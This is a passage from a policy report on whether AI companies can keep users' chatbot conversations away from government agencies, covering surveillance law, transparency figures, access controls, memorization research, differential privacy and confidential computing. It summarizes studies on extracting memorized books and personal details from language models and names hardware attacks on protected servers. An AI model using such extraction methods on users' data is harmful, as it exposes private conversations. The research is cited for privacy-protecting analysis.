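| Individual FISA order | A FISA judge who finds probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | The target's conversations and account data | No |
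| Section 702 directive | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence; the FISA court approves the yearly procedures, but not each target | Communications of foreigners believed to be abroad | No |

A Section 702 directive can also give an intelligence agency Americans' communications. If a targeted foreigner pastes an email from her American cousin into a chatbot, the agency gets the cousin's words too.

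OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police a user's conversations, and promises to tell the user first unless the law forbids it or the case is exceptional. It may disclose data without an order if it believes someone's life is in danger. It will also preserve data for an agency for 90 days, and then for another 90. OpenAI would therefore keep a copy of a conversation while the agency applied for a warrant, even if the user had deleted it and expected it to be gone within a month.

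Secrecy can last much longer than that. Google publishes national security letters once it is allowed to, and the FBI did not lift the secrecy requirement on an April 2011 letter until August 2024.

Agencies usually name the account they want, but they can also ask a company to identify whoever typed a particular text. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) discusses a warrant that required OpenAI to identify the user behind a known prompt. She points out that a company able to find one such account could probably list everyone who had typed the same thing. Police made similar demands of Google for everyone who had been near a crime scene, and these grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

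OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, which requires an order authorized by a judge under Irish law before disclosing their data. Agencies from other countries normally have to go through a treaty or another channel between governments. British users deal with the American company, and an agreement in force since October 2022 lets British authorities send it some orders directly. The Irish company offers less protection than it appears to if its American parent can open the same conversations, because US law requires American providers to produce data they control even when they store it abroad.

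### The law against volunteering data

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 partly serves as an information barrier. It generally forbids companies that offer communication, storage or processing services to the public from giving the government users' information without a subpoena or court order (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Users can sue a company that violates the Act.

Unlike OpenAI's published contract clauses, this law would probably cover an employee who gave a Pentagon official a user's conversations, or an engineer inside an agency who confirmed that an email address belonged to a ChatGPT user. The ban doesn't depend on the user's nationality, so it gives people outside the United States protection that the contract clauses don't.

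It does have exceptions, including for emergencies and for a company protecting its own rights or property. A company that catches foreign hackers attacking its systems might use the second exception to tell the NSA about them.

All this assumes that the act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it long before they existed, and someone who types a question into Claude isn't obviously communicating with anybody. Pfefferkorn argues that the act covers both prompts and replies. She cites the surveillance lawyers Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue from the law's history that a communication doesn't require a second person. She adds that for more than 20 years courts have treated data sent between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though the user is exchanging it with a machine.

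The government seems to agree. The agent who applied for the OpenAI warrant cited the act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. The FBI also got a warrant for a suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok.

Her argument is persuasive, partly because the act separately covers "computer storage or processing services" offered to the public, which fairly describes a chatbot. But courts haven't settled the question. If they rejected her argument, the main obstacle to a company volunteering conversations would be its own privacy policy, which it can change. Policies already differ. Under xAI's, the company asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which doesn't clearly commit it to requiring a warrant for conversations.

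### What happened to Section 702 in 2026?

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, for the first time since Congress created it in 2008. The House had voted down an extension the day before, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). McDaniel (2026) reported that even Republican leaders were worried about President Trump's choice of acting director of national intelligence, one of the two officials who run the program.

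The surveillance continued because the FISA court had approved another year of it in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that directives already in force remain binding until they expire. Companies that comply are still protected from lawsuits, and the court can still hold companies in contempt if they refuse. A company can challenge a directive, but in 2008 the court enforced one against Yahoo even though the surveillance law it was issued under had since expired. Yahoo executives later agreed to scan users' email partly because they expected to lose again, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters.

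It is less clear whether the government could serve a directive on a company that had none when the law lapsed. That could matter for AI companies, which are newer to this kind of surveillance than email providers.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the court's approval runs until March 17, 2027, as calculated by the Brennan Center, an advocacy group. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target. This would be a large change for foreigners, because the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025 and didn't have to show a judge that any of them was working for a foreign power.

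The lapse may be temporary. In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to do so before the new Congress takes office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Demand Progress opposes that plan on behalf of 27 groups in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Congress was still considering the question in early December.

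The groups want to require agents to get a court order before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. The FBI counted 7,413 such searches in 2025, although Goitein (2026) told Congress that the bureau doesn't track them all. Because the rule would cover only searches for Americans' messages, it wouldn't protect a Kenyan who uses ChatGPT in Nairobi.

### Which companies can the government serve?

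Until 2024, Section 702 covered phone companies, services that let people send messages, services that store and process data for the public, and other communication providers with access to messages. Some of these categories came from the Stored Communications Act. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that Google and Facebook count as storage services even though they are often free, so a free chatbot probably counts too.

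One company successfully challenged a directive. The FISA courts held that coverage depends on the particular service, so a company can be covered for its email but not for something else it sells, as the national security blog emptywheel (2023) explains. In April 2024 Congress responded by extending coverage to any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications.

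In the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee called this a technical change. The Brennan Center replied that the new wording covers almost every American business. Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer who had advised the court in the case, said the drafters were using very broad language because they wouldn't name the type of company they wanted to cover. Warner promised to narrow the wording, but Restore the Fourth, a privacy group, found that his amendment defined the covered companies by reference to classified information.

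No court has publicly ruled on whether AI assistants fall within Section 702, but they very likely do. Before 2024, an AI company might have argued that a chatbot doesn't help people communicate. That argument would have been awkward, because the same reasoning could have put its users' conversations outside the Stored Communications Act. The wider definition adopted in 2024 makes the argument nearly useless against a directive, since an AI company plainly has access to equipment that stores communications. A court could therefore find both that the government may compel an AI company to hand over conversations and that the company may volunteer them.

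If a cloud provider hosts the conversations and can read them, the government could serve a legal demand on that provider instead of the AI company. An information barrier inside the AI company would then be irrelevant.

### Buying data instead

An agency doesn't need an order to get data that someone is willing to sell. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company disclose a week of a customer's location records, and in June 2026 it extended the principle to shorter periods. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that agencies read these rulings as applying only when they compel disclosure, not when they buy the data.

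US government agencies buy a lot of personal data. According to press reports cited by Just Security, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that sometimes included the contents of messages. In 2024 the House passed a bill to ban many such purchases, but the Senate never took it up.

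The Stored Communications Act stops a provider from giving account records directly to the government, but not from selling them to a private broker, which can resell them to the government. The act protects the contents of conversations more strictly. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* says the company doesn't sell personal information to anyone.

Conversations could still be sold without an AI company's help. For example, the maker of a browser extension that can read every page a user opens could copy her chats and sell them, and no barrier inside the AI company would prevent this. Removing her name might not protect her either, since Just Security cites studies in which AI agents identified people from what they had written under pseudonyms.

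### What do transparency reports show?

Ordinary requests to AI companies are rising fast from a very low base. These are the half-yearly figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | Period | Requests for conversations and other content | Requests for account details | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
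| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

The newest figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* are about 11 times those of 18 months earlier. They are still tiny for a company whose weekly users, as Pfefferkorn notes, make up more than a tenth of the world's population.

National security orders don't appear in the table because US law lets companies report them only in ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. In the same period, it disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to ordinary requests, so national security orders could have affected anywhere from no accounts to nearly three times as many.

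A company can report in narrower ranges if it accepts a longer delay. Anthropic reports in ranges of 100 but waits a year. Its latest figure, 0 to 99, is for 2024, so it does not cover the period since Anthropic began working with the NSA.

A range that starts at zero isn't evidence that a company has received an order. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, reports "None", so OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to do the same if they had received no orders. But their lawyers may prefer to use ranges from the start, so that a later switch from "None" to a range doesn't reveal the first order.

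This kind of surveillance can cover a large number of accounts. FISA requests for content covered between 2,000 and 2,499 Google accounts in the first half of 2009 and at least 118,000 in the second half of 2023. Google received fewer than 500 of these requests in the later period, so each covered an average of at least 236 accounts. The figures are for all of Google's services and don't count Gemini separately.

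OpenAI's upper limit of 249 accounts is reassuring by comparison, but it might not reflect a search like Yahoo's. A company that scanned every user's messages for one suspect's digital signature might report a single order and a handful of accounts. These reports also leave out anything an agency bought.

### When the customer is also the enforcer

If a conversation leaked from an AI company to an intelligence agency, the government responsible for punishing the leak would also be the one that received it. The same government may be the company's customer and may be able to order it to hand over more. A securities regulator, by contrast, gains nothing when a bank leaks a client's secrets.

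Government agencies have separate budgets and different interests, though, and they often disagree. The NSA kept using Anthropic's model while the Pentagon was trying to blacklist the company. In Australia, secrecy rules kept the tax office from giving the Treasury the details of PwC's leak. But American agencies answer to the same president, and the attorney general, who helps run Section 702, also heads the department that would defend it in court.

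Courts are more independent. The FISA courts ruled against the government over which companies it could serve with directives, and a federal court in California overturned one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. But it is hard to get a case before a judge. Users can sue over an illegal disclosure, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on the government, but they first have to learn of the disclosure. Only the company is likely to know about a secret directive in time to challenge it.

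Congress has shown independence too, most clearly by letting Section 702 lapse against the president's wishes. But it has also undone some other checks. It widened Section 702 after the government lost in the FISA courts. The 2008 law that created Section 702 also protected phone companies from lawsuits by customers over the companies' earlier help with warrantless wiretapping. An AI company that broke the law to help an agency might reasonably hope for similar treatment.

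European regulators don't answer to the US government, and European law generally recognizes a foreign order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement. A company that received an American order conflicting with European law would at least have a strong reason to object. But European regulators can't inspect a classified American order, and European governments have their own intelligence agencies that may want the same data.

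The conflict of interest is only partial, because judges, legislators and foreign regulators can all act against an agency's wishes. But they usually need someone with inside knowledge to alert them. The company is the obvious candidate, so it matters whether working for the government makes it less willing to object.

### Do government contracts make companies less likely to resist?

OpenAI signed its first Pentagon agreement in mid-2025, so its reports allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In the second half of 2024, it disclosed data in response to 77% of requests for content and 75% of requests for account details. In the second half of 2025, the rates were 83% for content and 65% for account details. If the agreement had made OpenAI more compliant, both rates should have risen, but only the rate for content did.

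This is very weak evidence either way. OpenAI received only 13 content requests in the earlier period, so a single decision could move the percentage by almost eight points. A company may also disclose nothing because a request was badly drafted or because it had no matching data, neither of which is much evidence of its willingness to fight requests. And the figures exclude national security orders, where pressure from an intelligence agency would matter most.

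The best-known allegation of such pressure comes from Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the phone company Qwest. He said that the NSA denied Qwest contracts after he refused in 2001 to join a surveillance program he thought was illegal. Nacchio was fighting a conviction for insider trading when his claim became public, and no court confirmed it.

The government can also pressure a company that doesn't depend on its contracts. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, citing security concerns. It relaxed them two weeks later, after working with the company on what the commerce secretary called "alignment" with US interests. Nothing suggests that the dispute involved users' conversations. But a company may be less willing to challenge a directive after the government has suddenly restricted its main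 products.

A contract can also give the company some bargaining power. The NSA wanted Anthropic's model badly enough to keep using it during the Pentagon's ban, and an agency that depends on a supplier has a reason not to drive the supplier away. If the reports about Yahoo are right, a company that expects to lose in court can become less willing to resist, whether or not it has a contract.

Better evidence would require companies to publish how many orders they contested in court and how often they won. OpenAI and Anthropic now report only how many requests they received and how often they handed over data.

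## Can encryption and access controls do what office rules cannot?

Many of the barriers in earlier cases failed because someone ignored a rule, as Passi did at Morgan Stanley, or because nobody checked whether people were following it. Software can enforce some rules automatically. Access controls can stop an engineer from opening a file whatever reason he gives, and encryption can leave a company with nothing readable to hand over. Both leave gaps, and AI adds an unusual one, because a model trained on users' conversations can reveal some of them to people on the other side of a barrier.

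### The Brewer-Nash model

Computer security in the 1980s mostly followed military practice, in which files have secrecy levels and people have clearances. In 1989, *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, by Brewer and Nash, argued that this doesn't suit a financial firm, where an analyst's access must depend on what she has already seen. She may start by advising any oil company, but once she has seen one oil company's secrets, she must not see a competitor's.

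Their model groups all the files about one client into a dataset, and the datasets of competing clients into a conflict class. Under the read rule, a person may open a file if she has already opened something in the same dataset, or if she has opened nothing in that conflict class. In symbols, let x be a file's conflict class and y its dataset. A person may open file r only if, for every file c that she has opened before:

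x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r)

The computer therefore has to remember everything that each person has opened.

An AI company could put users' conversations in one dataset and an agency's project files in another, with both in the same conflict class. Suppose an engineer named Dana opens a user's conversation on Monday to trace a bug. On Thursday, her manager asks her to fill in for a sick colleague on the agency project. When she requests the project files, the system denies her access because she opened the conversation on Monday. She can still open the payroll system, which belongs to a different conflict class. A new engineer who has opened neither dataset could join the agency project, but would then lose access to users' conversations.

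Ordinary permissions might not catch this, because they cover only what Dana may open now, and a manager could quickly move her from one list to another. A permanent record of what each person has opened would have been useful at KPMG, where forensic accountants rotated between projects. The drawback is that the company must always have enough engineers who have never opened a conversation.

Dana could still leak a conversation without opening any agency file. If she pasted it into a bug tracker that both sides use, the agency's engineers could read it, much as TikTok's staff moved users' data over Lark. The write rule prevents this by letting a person write to a dataset only if she can't read unsanitized information from any other dataset. Information may go anywhere once it has been sanitized, which means disguised so that nobody can tell whom it is about. Brewer and Nash assumed that sanitizing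 was possible, though they noted that it requires enough data to keep people from working out where the information came from.

*Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) objected that the write rule would make normal work impossible. An analyst who had read the files of one bank and one oil company could no longer write anything, even though those clients don't compete. Sandhu proposed applying the rule to programs instead of people. The analyst could work for both clients, but any program she ran could read and write only one client's files, so malicious code hidden in it couldn't copy secrets from one to the other. He accepted that no computer rule would stop her from passing secrets to a newspaper by telephone.

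### Does training sanitize a conversation?

Sandhu's version suits AI companies because a program, rather than a person, trains a model. The program reads conversations and writes a model, which is a file like any other. If the company gives that model to an agency, it breaks the write rule unless training has sanitized the conversations. Whether training has sanitized them depends on how much of the training text someone can extract from the model.

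Language models memorize very little of most text they are trained on. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits of information in each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes. They cite a real model of this size that was trained on about 7 terabytes of data, roughly 2,000 times as much. They predict that for most modern models, nobody could reliably tell whether an average piece of text had been in the training data. This prediction is an extrapolation, because the largest model they trained had only 1.5 billion parameters.

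Some texts can be extracted at rates far above the average. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They got only 4.0% of it from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Harry Potter is presumably copied and quoted all over the internet, so the models had many chances to learn it, whereas a private conversation would normally appear in the training data only once.

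Repetition strongly affects memorization. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted texts in training data between 1 and 256 times and found that memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the dataset. Models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training and retained more of those that appeared only in the last quarter.

Some of the planted texts were chats with randomly assigned usernames. The researchers described a user's personality and offered ten usernames. For chats it had seen 64 times, the best model picked the right username 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

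These results are less reassuring for conversations than for web pages, because a company may use conversations late in training, when it fine-tunes a nearly finished model on a much smaller dataset. *TRAP* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on sensitive records is now routine and that fine-tuned models leak personal details at higher rates.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured such leaks. They fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion parameters on medical and legal conversations with invented personal details added. Given only a person's name, their method listed the right email address among its top 50 guesses about 15% of the time, or about 20% if the attacker already had the conversation with the personal details removed. For dates of birth, the rate from a name alone was below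 1%.

Some of the email guesses may have been lucky, because addresses often contain names. The researchers also repeated people's details across conversations and let the attacker see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Ordinary chatbot users generally can't see these probabilities, but an agency running its own copy of a model could.

A company could test a model for memorized conversations before handing it over, although simple tests miss some. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a model that had essentially no chance of reproducing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but about an 86% chance of producing it with a few small changes. A test that looked only for exact copies would have missed this, and a conversation reproduced with one word changed could still reveal a user's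 diagnosis.

Another approach is to sanitize conversations before training. *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) compared a model trained on 1,000 customer-service dialogues with one trained on artificial dialogues that preserved only the steps of the procedure. The model trained on the originals often reproduced customers' preferences, such as their price range, while the model trained on artificial dialogues did so less. This is close to what Brewer and Nash meant by sanitizing, but it works best when the company wants to teach a procedure. It would be harder to strip the personal details from a long conversation about someone's divorce and leave anything worth learning.

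### What differential privacy can promise

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. The training program limits how much any one example can change the model, and then adds random noise to hide the change. Imagine training the model once with an example and once without it. For any set S of possible models:

P(result is in S, with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result is in S, without it) + δ

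Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy, because the two results are harder to tell apart.

Google trained a model called VaultGemma with differential privacy, using an ε no higher than 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, one training example can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on roughly a million training samples that detected no memorization.

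The privacy protection made VaultGemma less capable. It performs about as well as ordinary models did five years earlier. On one test of general knowledge it scored 11%, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size.

The guarantee also protects less than a user might expect. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that each protected example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. The model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it generally will know a fact that appears in many.

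A user who mentioned her illness in ten conversations would therefore get a much weaker guarantee. The factor of 7.4 applies once for each sequence, so over ten sequences it compounds to about 485 million, which is no practical protection. Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect all of a person's data together when a company knows which data belong to whom, as an AI company does with its users' conversations.

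In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested Google's VaultGemma on passages that appear at least five times in a large public dataset. It reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, while two ordinary models of similar size reproduced about 11%. A finding of "no memorization" can therefore depend heavily on which passages the testers choose. The result doesn't contradict Google's guarantee, which never covered repeated text.

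A company that used conversations only for fine-tuning could apply differential privacy at that stage alone, which should reduce the model's quality less than applying it throughout training. Google maintains free software for this, which Sinha (2026) presented to privacy engineers in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. But *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that differential privacy, while sometimes better than other methods at reducing leaks, was unstable and could make the model worse.

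Ordinary training therefore doesn't sanitize conversations well enough to satisfy the write rule. The risk to any one user is small, and an agency that wanted a particular user's conversations would do much better to demand the stored copies. But a company with a billion users can't assume that none will be affected. Differential privacy that covers each user's whole history would come much closer to sanitizing the conversations, but it would make the model somewhat worse. It is simpler to supply agencies with a model that was never trained on private conversations.

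### The agencies' version of the problem

Intelligence agencies have the same worry about their own secrets. Their analysts see only the secrets they need for their work, but a model trained on everything would let any analyst ask about the rest. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond says in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026).

The agencies' suppliers, including Raymond's company, keep secrets out of the model's training data. When an analyst working on Iraq asks a question, the system searches the documents she has clearance to read and passes the relevant ones to the model. It often erases the exchange afterwards. An AI company could treat its users' conversations similarly, by looking up a user's own history when she asks a question and never training on it.

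In March 2026 The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was also planning secure facilities where companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train models on classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. Under the write rule, a model trained there could never return to the consumer side, so the Pentagon would have its own reasons to keep the two sides' models separate.

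### How confidential computing works

Access controls give users little protection from executives, who can change them, or from a warrant. Users would be safer if the company couldn't read their conversations at all.

Messaging apps such as Signal use end-to-end encryption to keep the company from reading users' messages. This works because their servers only have to pass messages along, whereas a chatbot's server has to read a question to answer it. Ordinary encryption protects the question on its way to the server and on the company's disks, but the company holds the keys and can decrypt it.

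Confidential computing processes data inside protected hardware designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it. Suppose Amina asks her phone whether a lump in her neck could be cancer. The phone decides whether to trust a machine with her question through remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the machine is running.

1. Before any of this, the company publishes its server software, along with a fingerprint of it, in a public log that nobody can quietly edit. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
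2. When a server starts, its chip computes the fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It also creates a pair of keys: a public one that locks messages, and a private one that unlocks them and never leaves the protected hardware.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. It signs with a secret that the manufacturer built in, so other machines shouldn't be able to forge the signature.
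4. Amina's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the public log. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone locks her question with the server's public key. It sends the question through a relay run by another company, which hides her internet address from the AI company.
6. The protected hardware unlocks the question, runs the model and encrypts the answer for her phone. An employee who inspected the server's memory from outside would see only scrambled data.
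7. The server deletes the question and the answer.

The proof in step 3 shows which software is running, not whether that software is harmless. If the published program sent the company a copy of every question, the attestation would still be accurate, but Amina would have no privacy. The system therefore depends on outsiders who read the software and would publicly report a problem.

### Systems already in use

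In 2024, Apple launched the first of these systems for a mass market, Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, for optional WhatsApp features such as summaries of unread messages. Google announced Private AI Compute that November for some features of its Pixel phones. The table compares each system, as its company presented it, with the usual arrangement for ChatGPT and Claude in late 2025.

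| System | Who can read the text | What the company keeps | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Only the user | Nothing after the answer | The software of every public release, with source code for some parts |
| Meta Private Processing | Only the user | No messages after processing | Software images, and a log of fingerprints held by a third party |
| Google Private AI Compute | Only the user | Nothing after the session | A technical description and an outside firm's review |
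| ChatGPT and Claude | The user, and authorized staff in some cases | Conversations, for a period set by policy | Policies and security certifications, but not the running software |

Apple offers the most to inspect. It gives researchers tools to run its server software on their own computers and has promised up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws. But few people can do this work, and most users will rely on their judgment.

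Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its system. NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing users' data, unless Google decided as an organization to expose it. That exception covers what happened at Facebook and Yahoo.

By late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both shown interest in such a system, but neither had moved its main assistant to one. In November 2025, OpenAI said its long-term plans included encrypting users' messages with keys held on the users' own devices. It was then fighting a demand from The New York Times for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. If only users had held the keys, OpenAI could not have handed over the conversations in readable form. Anthropic had published research with the security company Pattern Labs on running models inside protected hardware, partly to prevent theft of the models.

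The three deployed systems mostly handle short tasks, such as summarizing a recording. An assistant that remembers its users for years and works for hours on its own is harder to protect.

### Flaws in protected hardware

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack on protected hardware from Intel and AMD. It let them extract secrets that the chips were supposed to hide. It also let them forge attestations, the proofs that a machine is protected, so a phone might trust a machine that offered no protection. The forged attestations also undermined the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. About a month earlier, another team had announced Battering RAM, an attack that defeated memory protection on Intel and AMD machines.

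Both attacks require physical access to a server, and the chip makers replied that they don't promise protection against such attacks. That is a fair answer if the concern is a hacker abroad but a poor one if it is the operator, because the AI company or its cloud provider has physical access to every machine. Meta and Google both rely partly on AMD's technology. Apple uses its own chips, which neither team tested.

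A government could try to exploit such a flaw by ordering a company to open its data center. Section 702 directives can require a provider to give technical assistance as well as data. Good design makes such an order less useful. Apple's relay and the way its phones pick servers, for instance, are meant to prevent anyone from steering a chosen person's questions to a particular machine. An agency seeking one user's questions might have to compromise a large share of the servers, which would be much harder to hide.

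### Changing the software

A company can also weaken its own system with an update. If it added a program that copied questions, the server's fingerprint would change, and phones would not connect until the new fingerprint appeared in the public log. The company could still make the change, so confidential computing can't prevent what happened at Facebook, but it can give users notice.

The weak point is the app on the phone, which performs the check. The company that runs the servers usually writes the app too, and it could release a version that skips the check or sends a second copy of each question elsewhere. Researchers would have a good chance of noticing a version sent to everyone, but a much smaller chance of noticing one sent to a single person.

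This makes the app an attractive target for a legal order. In 2016 the FBI persuaded a judge to order Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the government could force a company to do this.

In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups. Apple then stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain. British users lost protection, but they found out within weeks. Yahoo could already read its customers' email, and they didn't learn about its reported scanning until more than a year after it began.

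### Features that need a history

Deleting every question after answering it would disable some of the features people like most. Users expect to find last month's conversation, and many want an assistant that remembers their allergies, so the company has to store that information.

The company could encrypt Amina's history with a key that only her devices hold. When she asked a question, her phone would send the relevant part of her history to the protected hardware, which would delete it after answering. If ordered to hand over her stored history, the company could produce only scrambled text. Confer, an assistant from Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, works roughly like this.

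The disadvantage is that Amina could lose everything if she lost her devices and had no backup of the key. An AI agent that works through the night would also need access to her files while her phone was off, so the protected hardware would have to hold her key for hours, giving an attacker or an agency more time to get it. A company could avoid these problems by keeping a spare key, but it would then have to use that key if a court ordered it to.

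Encryption doesn't hide a user's account details or roughly when she uses the service, so an agency could still demand those.

### Catching misuse without reading conversations

The hardest conflict is with safety. If the company can't read anything, the staff who review suspicious conversations can't spot a planned attack and report it.

Part of their work can move inside the protected hardware. An automated filter could read each question there and stop the model from answering dangerous ones, without telling the company anything. But someone planning an attack could keep rephrasing the question, and the company would never learn whom to ban. The filter could instead report only the account name, which would let the company close the account but not check whether the filter was right.

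Human reviewers can check what an automated filter flags, but they need to see the conversation to do so. Suppose users have a billion conversations a day and the filter wrongly flags one in 100,000. Reviewers would receive 10,000 innocent conversations every day, probably including many from novelists, nurses and security researchers. In November 2025, OpenAI proposed a version of this combination of filter and reviewers, in which a small, carefully vetted team would handle the most serious cases.

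Some exception of this kind is probably worth having, because the most capable models could help someone do enormous harm. But it reopens the system to legal orders. An agency could demand every conversation the reviewers had received, and could also try to make the company search for something new, as reportedly happened at Yahoo.

The public log would reveal a change to the filter's program. It might not reveal a new entry on the list of things the filter looks for, because companies have a good reason to hide that list from criminals, who would use it to avoid detection. To close this gap, the company could also put a fingerprint of the list in the public log and let someone it doesn't control read the list itself.

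## Would outside audits, legal duties or a separate company work better?

Even with encryption, only a person can check some things, such as the list of what a safety filter looks for. Users gain little if the company chooses that person, pays her and can fire her. The US government has had a similar problem protecting its own secrets, because some of its defense contractors belong to foreign companies.

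### How the Pentagon guards secrets from a contractor's owner

Suppose a British company buys an American firm that makes parts for military satellites. The new owner is entitled to the firm's profits, but the Pentagon doesn't want it to see the designs. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which inspects contractors for the Pentagon, sets out the options in *Mitigation Agreements*.

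Under a proxy agreement, the British company gives its votes to three American citizens who have security clearances and no earlier ties to either business. They join the board and run the firm as if they owned it. They need the owner's approval for only five things: selling a large part of the firm's assets, pledging its shares, merging it, dissolving it and filing for bankruptcy. The firm must also be viable as a business without its parent.

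A special security agreement is looser because the owner is represented on the board, alongside outside directors with clearances. However, the firm may need a special ruling to see top-secret information. Under both agreements, a committee of cleared directors oversees visits from the owner, and a written plan covers emails, phone calls and video meetings. DCSA reviews compliance every year.

A proxy agreement is much stronger than an ordinary information barrier because the owner can't overrule the people guarding the secrets. Yahoo's security team had no such protection from its chief executive.

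The system has worked less well in practice. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) examined 14 foreign-owned contractors and found that most of the trustees, its term for these outside directors, did little beyond checking that the firm had security policies and attending four meetings a year. Employees were supposed to report what they had discussed with visitors from the owner, but nearly all the reports gave only people's names and the title of the program. At two firms, proxy holders who received up to $50,000 a year to protect the Pentagon's interests were also the chief executives, a job that paid them more than $100,000.

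Nine years later, GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) found that inspectors depended on contractors to report their own foreign ties. One contractor had a foreign citizen on its board for 15 months without the inspectors knowing, until GAO's auditors found out. The inspectors' agency didn't know how many firms were operating under protective agreements. The Pentagon said the process was adequate, but GAO said the Pentagon had offered no evidence for this.

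Inspectors still struggle to keep up. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), which covers all contractors with clearances, DCSA completed only about a third of its required reviews in fiscal 2023. In 2025 it carried out more reviews, 4,634, and had 815 security violations on record. Mondaq's *Got It Covered Expanded FOCI Oversight for Contractors and Subcontractors* describes a proposed rule that would extend the foreign-ownership checks to many unclassified contracts and increase the yearly caseload from roughly 2,000 to 41,000.

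None of this shows how often foreign owners obtained secrets. GAO did not try to find out in 1996, and the 815 violations include some at firms with no foreign owner. Contractors reported most of the violations themselves, and most involved classified material on unclassified computers. Such mistakes are fairly easy to recognize because classified documents carry markings, whereas a ChatGPT conversation pasted into an engineer's notes would look like any other text.

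After a 1993 survey, two Pentagon agencies concluded that the most successful trustees had their own ways of checking whether the firm followed the rules, and that those who relied on the firm's managers did worse.

An AI company could adopt a version of this system in which three outside directors appoint the head of security on the consumer side and decide who may open users' conversations. The chief executive could not overrule them. The difficulty is deciding who should approve these directors. The Pentagon approves them at a defense firm, and it wants the secrets kept. Users have no equivalent organization, and a US agency would be a strange choice if they are worried about US agencies. A court or a European data protection regulator would have less of a conflict of interest.

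### What could an auditor test?

Tuch's statistical tests for banks work because a leaked secret can show up in trades. An AI company's auditor would have no such trace to look for, so she would have to test the barrier itself.

| Test | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the staff on government projects with the accounts that can open conversations | People with access to both sides | An engineer who asks a colleague to look something up |
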